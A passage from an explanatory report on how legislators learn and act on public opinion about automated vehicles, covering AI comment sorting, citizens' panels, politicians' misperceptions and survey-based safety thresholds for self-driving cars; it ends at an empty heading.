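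Kreps and Kriner put the accuracy of software that detects machine-written text at close to 90%, which is too low for screening letters to legislators. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 letters are machine-written and the detector classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It flags 45 of the 50, but also 95 letters that people wrote themselves, so about two-thirds of the flagged letters are flagged wrongly. Offices should instead check who sent each letter, because real constituents may use a chatbot to help them write, and someone can commit fraud by handwriting a letter in a stranger's name.

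An air quality regulator in Southern California had difficulty checking whether comments came from the people named as senders. In June 2025 its board was due to vote on fees for new gas heaters, and it received more than 20,000 comments opposing them through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. The board usually receives no more than five comments on its business. Staff contacted a small sample of the named senders. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had written and three said they knew nothing about it. The board rejected the fees by 7 votes to 5, and Canary Media reports that environmental and health groups have asked officials to investigate.

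*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, GovTech's reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, has a headline that goes beyond the evidence. CiviClick offers AI help with messages, but nobody has established how the campaign used it. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but almost 40 local governments also opposed the fees, according to the consultant behind the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Three of the five people who replied denied sending the emails, which is alarming but doesn't show what share of the 20,000 was fake. A regulator would learn more by asking every sender to confirm by email before it accepts a comment, then writing to a random sample of the postal addresses.

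### Sorting responses with AI

Governments also use language models to analyse consultation responses. The British government's Incubator for AI built Consult, which proposes a list of themes for each consultation question. Officials edit the list, and the software then assigns themes from it to every response. The Department for Transport has a similar tool, CAT, and estimates that it saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation. CAT also processes every response, whereas human analysts sometimes read only a sample of the responses to a large consultation.

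The evaluations measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the software's themes that a human reviewer agrees with) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the software found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators average F1 over all responses.

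| Test | Software and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier test) |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Consult, benefits campaign, first phase | 0.42 to 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Consult, benefits campaign, second phase | 0.86 | not measured |
| CAT, people worked independently | 0.75 | varied by question |
| CAT, people corrected its answers | 0.93 | not measured |

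CAT's two scores come from different sets of questions, but part of the gap probably arises because people who start from the software's answer tend not to change it. The Department for Transport acknowledges this risk. The independent test is the better guide to accuracy.

The same caution applies to the benefits consultation, where 125 reviewers checked Consult's work. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult's answers agreed with reviewers' answers more than reviewers' answers agreed with each other. But both reviewers started from Consult's answer. If each independently changed 27% of the responses, both would leave the answer alone in only 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% of cases. They would then seem to agree with each other less than with Consult, regardless of the quality of Consult's answers. The scores for Consult and for the pairs of reviewers also came from different phases, and experts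 had commented on the themes in between. In the first phase of the campaign test, the two people agreed with each other slightly more than with Consult, though agreement was low in every pairing.

The software's mistakes rarely change which themes rank highest. In the Scottish test, themes moved by about one place in the ranking on average. A missing theme is more serious, because a consultation is meant to find arguments that officials haven't thought of. Makinson and colleagues found that reviewers labelled 793 Scottish answers "Other", meaning that no listed theme fitted, while Consult used that label only 47 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or a way of marking hostile answers, and most of the missing themes had appeared in a longer list that Consult drew up and then condensed. Officials should therefore read the longer list. CAT's separate search for rare but useful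 points is a good idea for the same reason.

The choice of model also affects which themes are found. For *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four language models read 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. Each model correctly identified support or opposition in 93% to 96% of the comments that people had checked. But one model sorted the comments into an average of 137 themes and another into 237, and their labels hardly overlapped. Some of that difference is in vocabulary. Giving the models a fixed list of 17 categories reduced the disagreement, but the researchers think it mostly hid the comments that made several arguments at once. They suggest having people read the comments on which models disagree.

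That would be a useful safeguard for the UK government, which announced in 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every response. Officials will still review the themes.

### How a citizens' panel works

A citizens' panel, or deliberative exercise, usually begins with a lottery. For example, the organisers might write to 10,000 randomly chosen addresses, receive 400 acceptances, and draw 100 names from these so that the group matches the census on age, sex, education and neighbourhood. The 400 who accepted are probably more interested in the subject than the 9,600 who didn't, and the draw can't fully correct for this. Organisers can reduce the problem by also asking volunteers for their opinion of the technology and selecting a panel whose opinions match those in a survey of the public.

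Participants then receive information, ideally checked by people on different sides of the issue. They question experts and talk in small groups with a moderator. They answer the same questionnaire before and after the whole process. To find out whether the discussion changed their answers, the organisers also need to question a similar group who did not take part, because news of a crash could shift everyone's answers.

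The largest exercise on automated vehicles was an international citizens' debate in 2019, in which 945 people took part in 15 cities in North America, Europe and Asia. The organiser, Missions Publiques, is a French organisation that runs citizens' debates. Its page *Citizens’ debate on driverless vehicles* gives a figure of nearly 700, perhaps because that count leaves out some sessions. The cities used the same procedure and the same method of selecting participants. Missions Publiques (2019) describes the debate as building on an earlier one it held on driverless vehicles in France and on focus groups held by Arizona State University in the United States.

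Participants in every city were optimistic about driverless mobility, but they trusted and accepted vehicles less as the level of automation rose. In Lille, 60% were looking forward to it (POLIS, *Lille's citizens share their views on driverless mobility*, 2019). Participants there wanted it to fit in with cycling and walking, and to serve people with reduced mobility, people without a licence and people in rural areas. They also wanted the metropolitan authority to lead the change, according to a summary by Missions Publiques. A city can make most of these requests conditions of a permit.

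Other European participants questioned whether the technology deserved priority. *A participatory journey about Connected and Automated Vehicles promises*, a report for the European Commission, found that people mostly put walking, cycling and easy changes between kinds of transport first. The report concluded that the Commission's 2018 strategy on automated mobility didn't account well for such concerns.

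The British government's public dialogue, which McCool reported on in 2019, started with people's experience of features such as lane assistance, when they expected automated vehicles to arrive, and where they had got their ideas. It then covered their hopes and concerns about each level of automation and their reactions to several ways of introducing the vehicles. This order lets officials separate the views people brought with them from those they formed during the discussion.

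### Objections to panels

Panels are small. The 2019 debate averaged 63 participants per city. Lille's group wasn't quite a random sample, but if it had been, and was of average size, the margin of error on its 60% would be 12 points. Changes of opinion during the event are also hard to measure. If 30 of 100 participants change their answer, a net shift of ten points is still within the margin of error of about 10.6 points. Defenders of panels reply that panels are meant to show how people reason, which doesn't require thousands of participants. They can also point out that optimism in 15 separate cities is unlikely to be due to chance.

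But all those cities followed the same procedure, so a slant in the materials could have produced the same result everywhere. The fall in trust at higher levels of automation may be an example. Organisers presented automation as a series of steps, which may have led participants to see each step as more demanding than the last. People who heard only about a driverless taxi might have trusted it more.

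Sponsors are a related worry. The partners in the earlier French debate included the aircraft maker Airbus, the insurer Allianz and the transport operator Keolis, according to the Mobile Lives Forum, which was also a partner. Local authorities and a government ministry also took part, and one company may find it harder to steer a broad coalition. The best remedy is to publish the materials and let critics of the technology write part of them. Organisers could also give two versions of the materials to different groups and compare the results.

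Governments can ignore a panel. Lille's authority wanted to use the results in its new mobility plan, but nothing obliged it to. One of the messages from its session was to "go beyond one day of dialogue". Panels can have more influence, as one did in Ireland. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 members recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum. An authority that doesn't want to hand over the decision can at least promise, before the panel meets, to answer each recommendation in public.

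Even a perfect citizens' panel shows what people think after they have spent a day learning about an issue, which their neighbours haven't done. A panel is therefore less useful to a legislator who wants to follow constituents' current views than to one who wants to know which arguments would persuade them.

### Choosing between them

Suppose a city has to decide where robotaxis may stop to pick up passengers. Each channel would give it different information.

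| Channel | What the city could learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Which bus stops are too crowded, and how much kerb a wheelchair ramp needs | How many residents would accept the plan |
| Petition | That shopkeepers on one street feel strongly enough to organise | What their neighbours think, and what compromise they would accept |
| Citizens' panel | How residents weigh slower buses against easier pick-ups once they know about both | The exact share of the city that agrees |

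The city should consult first, then put the best arguments to a panel, and then survey residents on the options the panel found acceptable. If the panel meets before the consultation, its members may divide up the kerb without knowing that some people need room for a ramp.

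## How legislators perceive public opinion and respond to it

Even after a city consults the public, convenes a panel and runs a survey, its council members vote on what they believe residents want. That belief may come from the survey, or from an angry meeting, a conversation with a taxi driver or their own sense of what is reasonable. Public opinion therefore affects a rule only if legislators have some idea of it and a reason to act on it.

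### How accurate politicians' estimates are

For *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) collected 3,765 surveys from American politicians in 2012 and 2014, mostly state legislators and candidates for state legislatures. They asked politicians what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements covering nine issues in all, and compared the answers with large surveys of the public, one of which had 56,200 respondents. On average, politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were.

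| Statement | Actual support in the average district | Democrats' estimate | Republicans' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 53% | 42% |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 44% | 31% |
| Allow same-sex marriage (2014) | 57% | 55% | 41% |
| Provide universal healthcare (2012) | 57% | 52% | 33% |
| Let police question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 47% | 55% |
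| Abolish all federal welfare programmes (2012) | 9% | 26% | 38% |

When Broockman and Skovron estimated opinion in each district using multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), they found that politicians' guesses rose steadily with actual support but were consistently too low for liberal policies. A legislator may therefore correctly judge that her district supports a policy more than a neighboring district does, yet misjudge whether a majority supports it.

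In some districts the candidates of both parties answered, and the Republicans still tended to give more conservative estimates of the same voters, so the two estimates can't both have been right. Most of the politicians had taken no polls, and those who had taken more polls were not significantly more accurate. That may be because campaign polls mainly measure who is winning.

The gap on background checks probably makes politicians look worse than they are. In November 2016, Nevada voters approved background checks for private gun sales with just over 50% of the vote, and Maine voters rejected a similar measure by about 52% to 48%. Referendum campaigns publicise drawbacks that survey questions tend to leave out. A politician who guesses that half the district supports the checks may be predicting how people would vote after such a campaign, although the question didn't ask for that. The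 belief that about a third of constituents wanted to abolish all federal welfare programmes is harder to excuse.

Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, found that politicians in four countries with very different party systems also tend to overestimate how conservative voters are. They interviewed 866 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and surveyed the public on the same proposals. Of the politicians whose estimates they could check, 81% overestimated voters' conservatism, ranging from 64% in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, to 92% in Canada. The errors were largest on pensions, and right-wing politicians were not consistently less accurate than left-wing ones.

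Immigration was the exception. Belgian and Swiss politicians again overestimated the public's conservatism, but Canadian and German politicians underestimated it.

### Why politicians misjudge their voters

Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear too much from conservatives. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House. The difference was 41% in districts with a Republican member and 9% in districts with a Democratic member. This pattern fits the larger errors that Republican politicians made in judging public opinion.

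But the party balance of the people who contact legislators can't explain errors this large. Suppose a district has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 80% of the Democrats and 40% of the Republicans support a policy, so true support is 60%. If Republicans are 39% more likely to make contact, they make up 58% of the people the member hears from, and support among those people is 57%. A member who assumed they were representative of the district would be wrong by three points. For contact to explain an error of ten or twenty points, the Republicans who make contact would have to be much more conservative than other Republicans, or make contact much more often. That is plausible on guns, because National Rifle Association members are nearly four times as likely as the general public to contact elected officials.

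The explanation that conservatives contact politicians more often has less support outside the United States. Pilet and colleagues asked citizens for their opinions and whether they had contacted a politician in the past year. Conservatives were not consistently more likely than liberals to have done so, except on pensions.

Politicians also tend to assume that voters agree with them, a habit psychologists call projection. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, compared 22,373 judgements by Swedish members of parliament with surveys of their own parties' voters between 1985 and 2006. In Pereira's model, members had a 90% chance of correctly identifying the majority view among their party's voters when they shared it, but only a 52% chance when they didn't, which is little better than guessing.

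The Swedish members were also 12 percentage points less likely to be right about majority opinion when white-collar voters disagreed with it. Disagreement by less privileged voters had no such effect. Members who often met blue-collar unions made this mistake less often, so whom politicians meet does seem to matter, even if the number of letters from each party doesn't explain much.

In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), the political scientist Alexander Furnas said that lobbyists, civil servants, journalists and other unelected people who influence policy project their own views onto the public. They overestimated public support for policies they strongly favoured, and underestimated it for those they strongly opposed, by about 12 points in each case. Unlike politicians, they showed no general tendency to think the public more conservative than it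 is. Projection alone can't explain that tendency in politicians, because it would lead Democrats to think their constituents more liberal than they are. Furnas suspects that politicians differ because they hear directly from the public, and the people who turn up at meetings are older and better off than average.

Members of Congress also rely on staff to tell them what their constituents want. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 senior aides, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors. Although 80% said constituents' opinions were very or extremely important in their advice, most estimated those opinions badly on five issues, including the minimum wage and gun control. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors. In an experiment, aides were more likely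 to treat a message as representative of constituents when it came from a business than from an ordinary constituent.

Another experiment tested the effect of campaign donations. To make it easier for aides to admit to something embarrassing, the researchers asked them only how many statements on a list were true of them. Some aides' lists had an extra statement, which said they had changed their view of a bill after a group gave money to their member. The difference in the average count implied that this was true of about 45% of aides. That figure is very rough because there were only 101 respondents. Fewer than one in ten of the aides invited took part in the survey, which is another reason not to rely on its exact numbers.

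### Officials' views of automated vehicles

None of these studies included questions about automated vehicles, so they can't show whether legislators overestimate or underestimate public hostility to robotaxis. It is also unclear which position would count as conservative, since a conservative could oppose strict rules because they restrict business or support them because they limit changes to the streets. In the Teamsters' poll, Democrats were more opposed than Republicans to "driverless" vehicles but not to "fully autonomous" ones.

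Researchers have surveyed American officials about their own views, which matter if officials project them onto the public. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) reports an October 2020 survey of 690 local officials. It found that 39% supported automated vehicles as a policy more strongly than they were willing to ride in one, 10% were more willing to ride than to support the policy, and 51% gave matching answers. Tennant and colleagues' survey of the British public similarly found that far more people favoured developing the technology than would be comfortable riding in it.

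Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the gap may have arisen because officials overstated their support for the policy, or because, as regulators, they were keeping an open mind about a technology they didn't yet trust with their own lives. Officials who had often used apps such as Uber before the pandemic were more supportive than those who had not. If these officials also assume that their constituents share their views, a council of frequent Uber users might overestimate how welcome robotaxis would be, but nobody has tested this.

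The same officials' attitudes to AI varied with how it would be used. Supporters of using it to plan for natural disasters outnumbered opponents by 45 percentage points, but opponents of using it in decisions about prison sentences led by 32 points. A legislator's general view of AI is therefore a poor guide to their view of a particular use.

*Policies for Autonomy* (2020) reports a 2018 survey of unelected planning and transport officials in American cities with at least 100,000 people. The survey listed policies that could shape the arrival of automated vehicles, such as turning car lanes over to pedestrians and buses, requiring the vehicles to have zero emissions, and charging drivers by distance and congestion. More than 70% of respondents personally supported each one, but fewer than 40% thought any of them had political support in their city. Nearly three-quarters favoured road charging,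 but only 11% were confident that their city had the legal power to introduce it.

These officials thought politicians were much less keen than they were themselves, so they weren't projecting their own views. They may have been right, but if they were too pessimistic, the mistake would be hard to discover, because an official who expects the council to refuse a proposal may never write it. The survey also listed policies that planning organisations already recommended, and the people who replied were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Both surveys were done before robotaxis reached most of the American cities that now have them, so officials may since have changed their minds.

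### Giving legislators accurate figures

If politicians misjudge public opinion only because they lack information, a good poll should help. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested this in New Mexico during a special summer session of the legislature in 2008 on the governor's spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

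Kalla and Porter (2020) had much less success in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*. They invited 2,346 state legislators to use an online dashboard of public opinion. Only 11% looked at it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked were no better at estimating what their constituents wanted.

The dashboard in the first experiment covered issues such as abortion, the minimum wage and gun sales. Some legislators could see figures for their own district, and others only for their region of the country. In a follow-up survey, legislators' estimates were wrong by an average of 18 points on issues where they had seen district figures, 16 points where they had seen regional ones, and 18 points where they had seen none. But only 55 legislators had both looked at the dashboard and answered the follow-up, so the experiment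 could easily have missed a small improvement. It is therefore stronger evidence that legislators lacked interest in the data than that they failed to learn from it.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the results. The New Mexico survey concerned proposals that the legislators were about to vote on, while the dashboard covered long-running national disputes on which most of them had probably made up their minds. A legislator who defies constituents on abortion may be following a party or a conviction that a poll figure won't change. The New Mexico legislators also didn't have to log in to a website to find their results. Butler and Nickerson looked at real votes, while Kalla and Porter's follow-up survey asked legislators how they would vote on each issue. The district figures made no clear difference to those answers, but legislators may answer a hypothetical question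 from conviction and still give way to a district poll when they have to defend a real vote. Neither experiment was designed to separate these explanations.

The details of a rule on automated vehicles seem closer to the New Mexico case. Few legislators have a long record on whether a remote worker may supervise three robotaxis or ten, and the parties have no traditional position on it. Someone with a good district poll on such a clause should probably send each member a one-page summary shortly before the vote rather than a link to a website.

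A simple prompt may also help officials judge public opinion more accurately. In a second study, Pereira asked 2,917 local officials in Switzerland to estimate support in their municipality for two national referendums a few days before the vote. Pereira could then compare the estimates with the actual results, a better check than a survey. Officials first encouraged to think about the whole electorate, not just the people who came to mind most easily, were 4 to 9 percentage points more likely to identify the majority side in their municipality. Encouraging officials to set aside their own views made them less likely to project those views onto voters, but didn't make their estimates more accurate.

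### Salience

Legislators who know what the public wants may still do something else. In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies and concluded that public opinion had affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases they tested. The effect was stronger on issues that mattered more to people. Three years later he argued that such estimates were too high, because researchers need polls and pollsters mostly ask about issues people already care about. The public probably has less influence on the many details that polls never cover.

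Salience matters because legislators mainly fear opinions that could lose them votes. Suppose that 70% of a district's 100,000 voters want robotaxi companies to be able to expand, but only 0.5% of these supporters, or 350 people, would change their vote over it. Suppose also that 5% of the 30,000 opponents, or 1,500 people, would change theirs, because they drive taxis or live beside a noisy depot. A legislator who sides with the opponents has then judged the electoral risk correctly, although anyone who looked only at a poll of support would think it a mistake. To measure salience, a pollster has to ask whether the issue would affect people's vote, and people may overstate how much it would.

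A subject can also become prominent in a campaign without deciding many votes. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses from AI, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The AI policy publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Politicians may act on an issue because they expect voters to care about it at the next election, even if it decided few votes at the last one.

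Voters who find AI in general salient don't necessarily find automated vehicles salient. Someone who worries about a child's chatbot, for example, may have no view on robotaxis. Robotaxis may also be the only AI issue a bus driver cares about.

### The thermostat

Policy also affects opinion. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for more heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. When people tell a pollster that they want more or less of something, they are comparing what they want with what they think they have:

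relative preference = preferred policy level − actual policy level

Suppose voters on average want officials to inspect each robotaxi fleet four times a year.

| Actual inspections per year | Relative preference | What voters tell a pollster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 − 1 = +3 | We want many more |
| 3 | 4 − 3 = +1 | We want slightly more |
| 6 | 4 − 6 = −2 | We want fewer |

The voters want four inspections throughout. But a pollster who asked only whether there should be more or fewer would report a collapse in support for inspections, and a company could cite that result as evidence that the public had turned against regulation.

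In YouGov's May poll, 71% of Americans expressed a relative preference, for more regulation of driverless cars than there was at the time. If Congress passed a strict law and the figure fell to 50%, the fall could mean that the law had given many people what they wanted, or that they had come to trust the cars and wanted less regulation than before. To tell which, a pollster has to ask both before and after the law how much regulation people want, for example how many inspections there should be.

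Wlezien's evidence came from government spending, especially on defence, where changes make the news. People can't react to a change they haven't noticed, and few would notice a change in the number of robotaxi inspections. In later work, Wlezien and Stuart Soroka found that the public reacts less clearly in federal systems, where it is harder to tell which government is responsible. That is a problem for American polls on automated vehicles, because Congress and the states are still arguing over who should regulate the vehicles.

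The public's thermostatic reaction against government policy may also affect whom politicians hear from. Broockman and Skovron think that a reaction against President Obama's policies helped drive conservative activism in the years they studied, and that the direction of politicians' errors could change under a different president. If so, politicians would tend to overestimate opposition to whatever the current government is doing. The European and Canadian evidence doesn't fit this well, because politicians overestimated conservatism both in Canada, which had a Liberal government at the time, and in Belgium, which had a right-wing coalition.

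### Whose opinion counts

Legislators may respond to some people's opinions more than others'. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy from 1981 to 2002. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, the views of affluent people (at the 90th percentile of income) and the positions of interest groups. After accounting for the other two groups, they found that the views of middle-income people had almost no effect on what the government did. The government adopted about 18% of changes when one in five affluent people supported them, and about 45% when four in five did.

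Peter Enns replied that people on middle and high incomes usually want the same things, so most people would get much the same policies whichever group politicians followed. Omar Bashir added that this similarity makes it hard to separate the two groups' effects on policy. In simulations, Gilens and Page's method could miss real influence by people on middle incomes.

In 2017 Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found only 185 cases in the same data where majorities of the affluent and of people on middle incomes disagreed. The affluent got their way in 53% of them and people on middle incomes in 47%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

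Gilens and Page answer that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no influence of their own. This is fair, since they would lose out whenever the rich changed their minds. But the 185 disagreements don't suggest that they always lose, so the claim that ordinary Americans have almost no influence seems too strong. The affluent may still have more than their share. Pereira's Swedish results suggest one way this could happen without donations or bad faith. Politicians who mistake the views of privileged voters for those of the majority will favour those voters while trying to represent everyone.

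The two groups might disagree about whether a city should give kerb space to robotaxis or buses. A legislator could ask a pollster to split the results by income, but the survey would need to be large, because the richest tenth of a poll the size of YouGov's is only about 111 people.

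## Turning attitudes into the terms of a rule: safety levels and crash ethics

A legislator may learn from a poll that constituents want robotaxis to be safe, but a law has to specify how safe. Researchers have used attitude data to propose two terms of such a law. One is the safety threshold, the level a vehicle must reach before regulators allow it on the road. The other is crash ethics, or whom the software should protect when it can't avoid a collision.

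### How to ask about the threshold

The simplest method is to ask people how much safer than a human driver an automated car would have to be before they rode in it. People understand the question, and their answers are already in the form required for a law. But respondents give up nothing by demanding more safety, so their answers tend to be high.

Researchers can use acceptable-risk ratings to estimate how much safer than human drivers people want self-driving cars to be, without asking respondents to make the comparison themselves. They ask one group how acceptable various death rates from human driving are, ask another group the same about self-driving cars, and compare the answers.

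In a choice experiment, people weigh safety against price. Suppose they choose between robotaxi rides that differ in fare and crash risk. Each extra dollar lowers a ride's appeal by 0.2 units, and going from a quarter of the human crash rate to half of it lowers the appeal by 0.6. The average respondent would then pay 0.6/0.2, or $3 more per ride, for the safer car. This is more realistic than asking how safe cars should be without mentioning price, but it measures only what passengers would pay. It leaves out pedestrians, who pay no fare and can't avoid the risk by declining the ride.

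### Four to five times as safe

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) collected ratings of acceptable risk from 499 people in China. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent, 2020) added 549 people in South Korea. Respondents rated a series of death rates, from one person in 1,000 a year to one in 10 million, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". About half rated them as risks of human driving, and the others as risks of self-driving cars in an imagined future where those cars did the daily driving.

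Fewer people accepted a risk as it rose, and the answers lay close to a line of this form:

share who accept = a − b × log(deaths per person per year)

The researchers fitted a line for each kind of vehicle and read off the death rate that a given share of respondents would accept. Half of the respondents would accept the following rates.

| Deaths per million people per year | China | South Korea |
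|---|---|---|
| Acceptable from human driving | 2.1 | 10 |
| Acceptable from self-driving cars | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| **Ratio** | **4.2** | **4.5** |
| Actual road deaths | 188 | 85 |

The researchers concluded that people want self-driving cars to be, in round numbers, four to five times as safe as human drivers. Across acceptance levels from 30% to 80%, the ratio averaged 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea. For injuries in China, it was only 2.4.

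The ratio is more useful than the death rates used to calculate it. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept no more than 2.1 deaths per million from human driving, about a ninetieth of the actual figure. A government that enforced this limit would have to ban ordinary cars. People evidently put up with far more risk than they call acceptable, because they need to get to work. The 2019 study nevertheless uses these answers to derive a stricter, "broadly acceptable" standard, under which self-driving cars would be about a hundred or more times safer than current traffic. Legislators have little reason to adopt that standard as a legal threshold.

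Liu, Wang and Vincent also tested the ratio on Korean students. One group read about a human taxi driver with average safety, and another about a self-driving taxi five times as safe. Both groups rated the risk as equally acceptable (4.6 on a ten-point scale). This fits the earlier result, but a taxi two or three times as safe, which the researchers didn't test, might have scored just as well. A self-driving taxi that was only as safe as the human driver had scored 4.0, just 0.6 points lower.

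The samples are another weakness, because interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls and bus stations. Liu and colleagues don't consider the result ready for use in regulation. The result is evidence that many people want a wide safety margin, but a legislator shouldn't write "four times as safe" into a bill because of it.

### Why people want more than equal safety

The same researchers asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with a driver of average safety. Some read that the driver was a person, others that it was a self-driving car. Those who read about the self-driving car reported more fear and less trust, and found the risk less acceptable. Lower trust statistically explained the lower acceptance, but fear did not. A survey of Korean students gave the same result.

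Trust in this study meant trust in the car's driving performance. The students had just read that this performance was average, and some of them probably didn't believe it. If so, part of the demand for extra safety comes from doubt about the evidence, and independent crash data might reduce that doubt more effectively than a stricter threshold would.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) used direct questions to Americans to identify two other reasons why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In a YouGov sample of 1,745 people, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason was their high opinion of their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated themselves higher wanted a safer car. The other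 was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs as well as a person. Respondents generally demanded less safety from a human Uber or Lyft driver than from a self-driving car.

The slider for rating one's own driving started at "average", so respondents could not rate themselves any lower. Shariff and colleagues therefore asked a second sample of 896 people to rank themselves among American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them.

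Their third study casts doubt on self-confidence as a cause. They told half of about 1,900 online participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. Those participants lowered their own ranking from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars hardly changed. People who think they drive well may simply care a lot about safety.

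A good driver also has a sound reason to reject a car that is slightly safer than average. Most drivers can be safer than the average, though not safer than the median, when a few drivers have many of the crashes. Suppose nine out of ten drivers have one crash every 20 years and the tenth has 11, so the average is two. A car that is 10% safer than average has 1.8 crashes, which is worse than nine of the ten drivers. Real crash risk is also concentrated, among drivers who are drunk, very young or reckless.

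The choice of which human drivers to compare with therefore matters as much as how many times safer the car must be. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes "positive risk balance", the common principle that a self-driving car should be safer than a human-driven one. It also mentions a stricter comparison, with unimpaired drivers only. Britain chose a third standard, a "careful and competent" human driver. Streetsblog USA (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, called the ordinary human standard "way too low".

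The average human driver is a reasonable safety standard for pedestrians, because they are exposed to all the drivers who pass, including drunk ones. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that researchers mostly ask how risky automated vehicles seem and seldom ask the same about human drivers. It also cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than drivers did. Shariff and colleagues asked only about riding in automated vehicles, so their thresholds don't show how safe people would require a passing one to be.

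### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, argued that a high safety threshold for self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. They modelled 500 possible futures, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars are 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of all miles 40 years after their introduction. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect. Drivers then switch faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

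A simpler invented example shows where the difference comes from. It makes these assumptions:

- Human drivers would cause 400,000 deaths a decade if they drove every mile, and neither their skill nor the amount of travel changes.
- Under the early threshold, regulators admit cars that are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars improve with use and are on average 20% safer in the first decade, 60% in the second and 90% in the third. Their share of miles is 10%, then 30%, then 50%.
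- Under the late threshold, regulators wait ten years for cars that are 90% safer. Developers manage this with test fleets alone. The cars' share of miles is 10% in the second decade and 30% in the third.

The lives saved in each decade are 400,000 × share of miles × reduction in risk.

| | Early threshold | Late threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First decade | 8,000 | 0 |
| Second decade | 72,000 | 36,000 |
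| Third decade | 180,000 | 108,000 |
| **Lives saved** | **260,000** | **144,000** |
| **Deaths over 30 years** | **940,000** | **1,056,000** |

Waiting leads to 116,000 more deaths here. Nearly all of them occur in the second and third decades, because the cars introduced later are always ten years behind in replacing human drivers.

The result depends on people continuing to adopt the cars after early crashes. Suppose a crash in the first decade causes such a backlash that the cars never exceed 10% of miles. The early threshold then saves 8,000 + 24,000 + 36,000 = 68,000 lives, fewer than half as many as the late one. With these numbers, early introduction saves more lives on average unless the chance of such a backlash is above about 60%.

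Kalra accepts this point, and thinks the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of Nuro, which develops automated vehicles. According to RAND, neither he nor his employers influenced the work.) Liu and colleagues put more weight on the danger that cars that are only slightly safer could turn the public against the technology, because their earlier research found that people judge a crash more severely when a self-driving car is involved. But they concede that a threshold of four or five times would deny developers the road experience they need to reach it.

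"Four times as safe" means 75% fewer deaths, which is one of the stricter thresholds that Kalra and Groves tested, so the survey answers conflict with the model. The conflict is less severe in practice because a state can issue permits for a small fleet at a modest threshold and require better results before the fleet may grow. Few people would then be exposed to the early cars, and developers could still learn from them, as robotaxi companies have from limited fleets in a few cities.

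### What the crash records show

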